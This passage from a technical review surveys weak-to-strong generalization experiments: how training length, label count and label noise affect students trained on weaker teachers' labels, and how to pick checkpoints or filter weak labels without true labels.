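In experiments with real language models, Yao, Wang and colleagues trained every student for one epoch to limit overfitting, and varied the length of pretraining instead. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned only a linear layer on top of each frozen checkpoint, using labels from teachers with about 1 billion parameters.

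The first 15 or so Pythia checkpoints produced essentially no gain. The gain then appeared, grew, and eventually levelled off with some fluctuation. A student's pretraining therefore matters a lot, but because fine-tuning was fixed at one epoch, the experiment can't show whether more epochs would have destroyed the gain.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training length directly in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their task was to pick the more harmless of two replies. The teacher trained on 4,000 true labels and the student on 4,000 weak ones. Pythia-70M was the teacher for students from the Pythia family, and the smallest GPT-2 was the teacher for students from the GPT-2 family. They then increased the number of epochs and measured the students' accuracy on new inputs.

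Students in both families became less accurate as the number of epochs increased. The largest GPT-2 student ended up below its teacher's accuracy of 90.95%. Theories that assume unlimited weak labels don't predict this, since in them a student that trains forever becomes exactly as good as its teacher. But a student that memorizes 4,000 labels can pick up the teacher's mistakes and also make new ones where it has few examples. Linear students with few weak labels can do worse than their teachers for the same reason.

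Longer training did improve the students' calibration, meaning that the probabilities they gave their answers came closer to how often those answers were right. The small teachers were better calibrated than the larger students, so the students became better calibrated as they came to resemble their teachers.

This experiment supports the claim that overtraining eliminates the gain, but the teachers were right more than 90% of the time, so the students had little room to improve. The largest student was very small by current standards. The convolutional networks in *From Linear to Nonlinear* also lost accuracy when overtrained on 20,000 weak labels.

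### More weak labels

Zeinalpour and Najafi predict that a student trained to convergence does best with an intermediate number of weak labels. They cite *Distillation Scaling Laws* as evidence that the same thing happens in large language models and say that, to their knowledge, it is the first such evidence at that scale.

In that study, Busbridge and colleagues at Apple pretrained the students from scratch on English web text instead of fine-tuning pretrained ones. At each position, the student's target was the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and the actual next token played no role. Every token therefore supplied one weak label, which held much more information than a yes-or-no label.

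The experiments used models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and measured cross-entropy on held-out text, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next. The weak-to-strong experiments kept the teacher fixed and varied the amount of training text for the student from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens.

Students larger than their teachers could outperform them when trained on enough tokens. With still more tokens, the student's cross-entropy rose again and eventually matched the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues explain this final match by the student's ability to represent its teacher, but say this does not explain why the student does better for a time before that.

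Zeinalpour and Najafi are right that the gain rises and falls with the amount of data, but that pattern doesn't confirm their mechanism. Their linear student has fewer labels than parameters and fits every label exactly. A student with a few billion parameters trained on 512 billion tokens has more than a hundred tokens per parameter and can't memorize them all. It loses its gain because it has nearly unlimited labels, the situation that Medvedev and colleagues study.

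More tokens also meant more training steps in these runs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more labels from that of longer training.

All the models used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, but it did not preserve the gain. The students lost their advantage, whereas Zeinalpour and Najafi predict that a student limited by its width keeps its gain however many labels it gets. The larger students presumably had enough capacity to copy their teachers.

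The experiment provides little evidence about hard tasks, because most of the models scored close to random guessing on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also varies the length of pretraining, but for the teacher rather than the student. Its student has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 50 billion tokens, with a loss that mixes the teacher's predictions with the real text. When the teachers had trained on 300 billion tokens, a teacher of the student's size improved the student's results on downstream tasks by 4.3%, compared with 3.5% for a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.8% for an 8-billion one. When the teacher was no larger than the student, training the teacher longer always helped the student. Because the student also learns from real text, these results can't show whether extra weak labels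 alone would erase a gain.

There is less evidence on how the number of labels affects fine-tuning, and the modified MNIST experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* was too noisy to add much.

### Do networks learn correct labels first?

Early stopping makes most sense if networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. In 2020 Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved for random label noise that gradient descent with early stopping is robust to wrong labels, and that a network has to move far from its initial weights to fit them.

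Many experiments with random label noise fit this picture, including recent ones by Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones and trained several image classifiers until each had fitted nearly all its labels or had trained for 500 epochs. When only some labels were random, accuracy on new images rose early, peaked and then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels.

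Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a different order. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 (where 100 + 20 gives 7), with some answers replaced by random wrong ones. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the correct ones. The difference in speed was modest, but it appeared with every optimizer they tried, whether or not the network was large enough to memorize everything. It also appeared in a three-layer network on MNIST.

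Liu and Lu trained on the whole dataset at every step. They suggest that, under those conditions, each wrong label pushes the weights harder than each correct one does. They think this challenges the usual justification for early stopping.

Liu and Lu compared how fast a network fits two groups of training labels, while Ketha and Ramaswamy measured accuracy on new images, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. A network can fit some wrong labels early and still be getting better at the task. But Liu and Lu's result does show that networks don't always fit correct labels first.

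Fitting wrong labels also doesn't necessarily erase the correct rule from a network. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, Liu and Lu could extract a nearly perfect adder from the trained network. Each hidden unit's weights follow a roughly periodic pattern, and the strongest frequency in each unit carries the rule for addition. Keeping only that frequency removed most of what the network had memorized. This method requires knowing what the rule looks like. A more general method, which sorted whole units into those that generalize and those that memorize, improved accuracy much less.

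Ketha and Ramaswamy recovered the hidden knowledge with a simpler probe. For each class, they took the activations in some layer for the training images with that label, and found the subspace that these activations mostly occupy. They then assigned each new image to the class whose subspace was closest in angle. After the network's own accuracy peaked, the probe's accuracy usually fell less and settled at a higher level. In many cases, they could also use a related linear probe to edit the network's last layer, which immediately made the network itself more accurate. Neither probe needs any correct labels.

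This probably would not work on weak labels. When Ketha and Ramaswamy randomize 80% of the labels in a ten-class problem, about 28% of a class's images still carry the right label, because some random labels are correct by chance. Each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 8% of the images, so averaging over many examples recovers the right one. But if a weak teacher labels every black cat a dog, averaging does not remove the error, and a probe built from those labels would learn to repeat it.

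The theorem by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak and the 2026 experiments by Ketha and Ramaswamy and by Liu and Lu therefore apply mainly to random noise. The direct evidence on weak labels comes from the decline that Burns and colleagues saw within one epoch and from the epoch experiment by Yao, Yang and colleagues. *From Linear to Nonlinear* also uses labels from a trained teacher, and its student learns the correct ones first when labels are plentiful. But its task is artificial, and with fewer labels the student's fit to the weak labels improves before its accuracy on new inputs does.

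In preliminary tests with artificial teachers, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate, and that the confidence term could still help when the errors were easy to imitate. So the order in which a student learns correct and wrong labels probably depends as much on the teacher as on the student.

### Choosing a checkpoint without true labels

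In ordinary machine learning, practitioners stop training when accuracy on held-out labels stops improving. If the held-out labels come from the weak teacher, this picks out the point where the student agrees most with the teacher, which can come much later than the point where the student is most accurate.

In the worked example with a teacher error of 0.10, the student has unlimited weak labels, and its average squared disagreement with the teacher on new inputs after training time t is 0.81·exp(−2t) + 0.09·exp(−0.02t).

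| Training time t | Disagreement with the teacher | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.049 |
| 7.5 | 0.077 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.060 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.000 | 0.099 |

The student's disagreement with the weak labels falls to zero, so a supervisor who relied on those labels would never stop training. With a finite number of labels, though, the disagreement can start to rise because the student fits quirks of its sample. Weak labels can detect that kind of overfitting, which may be why they recovered some of the lost performance for Burns and colleagues.

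In the table, the disagreement falls very quickly until about t = 3 and slowly after that, which suggests stopping soon after the bend as a rule of thumb. The bend is this clear only because the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100, and the rule would miss any small part of the target that the student learns slowly.

As Li and Cai showed with their two contrasting cases, weak labels alone can't settle whether a student has improved. Their proof uses an identity for squared error:

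gain = (average of teacher² − average of student²) − 2 × (average of truth × (teacher − student)).

Unlabeled inputs are enough to calculate the first bracket, but the second requires true labels. Without them, any method will, in the worst case, get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time, however many unlabeled inputs it has. The same problem applies to comparing two checkpoints, where one checkpoint takes the place of the teacher.

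But the identity also shows that very little is missing. Its second bracket is a single average, and inputs on which the two models agree contribute nothing to it. So for yes-or-no tasks, a supervisor needs to check only the inputs on which two checkpoints disagree.

If two checkpoints disagree on 5% of inputs and the better one is right on 60% of those, its accuracy is 1 percentage point higher. Detecting this difference at two standard errors takes about 2,000 true labels on randomly chosen inputs, but only about 100 if the supervisor labels just the disagreements. But the disagreements are likely to be on hard questions, which a supervisor weaker than both checkpoints may not be able to answer.

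Supervisors can also try to remove the wrong labels, so that stopping at the right time matters less. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations to predict whether each of its answers is correct. Training this network requires true labels, but they can come from a different dataset with the same kind of task. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained it on MMLU and used it to choose weak labels on five other benchmarks. About 98% of the labels they kept were correct. The table gives average accuracy across those benchmarks for three of their students.

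| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student before fine-tuning | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Filtered weak labels were almost as good as the same number of true labels. The predictor transferred well between benchmarks in the same format but poorly between formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

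All three students were much better than their teachers before training on any weak labels. OLMo2-13B would score 83% on the usual performance gap recovered metric after training on random weak labels, although they improved its accuracy by less than a point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the student's own starting point, which gives 12%. A pretrained student can therefore outperform its teacher even when the weak labels barely helped.

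Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong language models overfit wrong weak labels on mathematics problems. But filtering out the wrong labels lowered the quality of the remaining questions, and the student then did poorly on hard ones. Their two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and some of their models recovered up to 100% of the performance gap.

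Uzunoğlu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train students on filtered weak labels for competition mathematics. These students made 89% to 93% of the improvement that true labels gave, compared with 72% to 85% for students trained on randomly chosen weak labels. Only about 69% of the filtered labels were correct. The researchers didn't vary the length of training, so it is unknown whether students trained on filtered labels would still lose accuracy with longer training.
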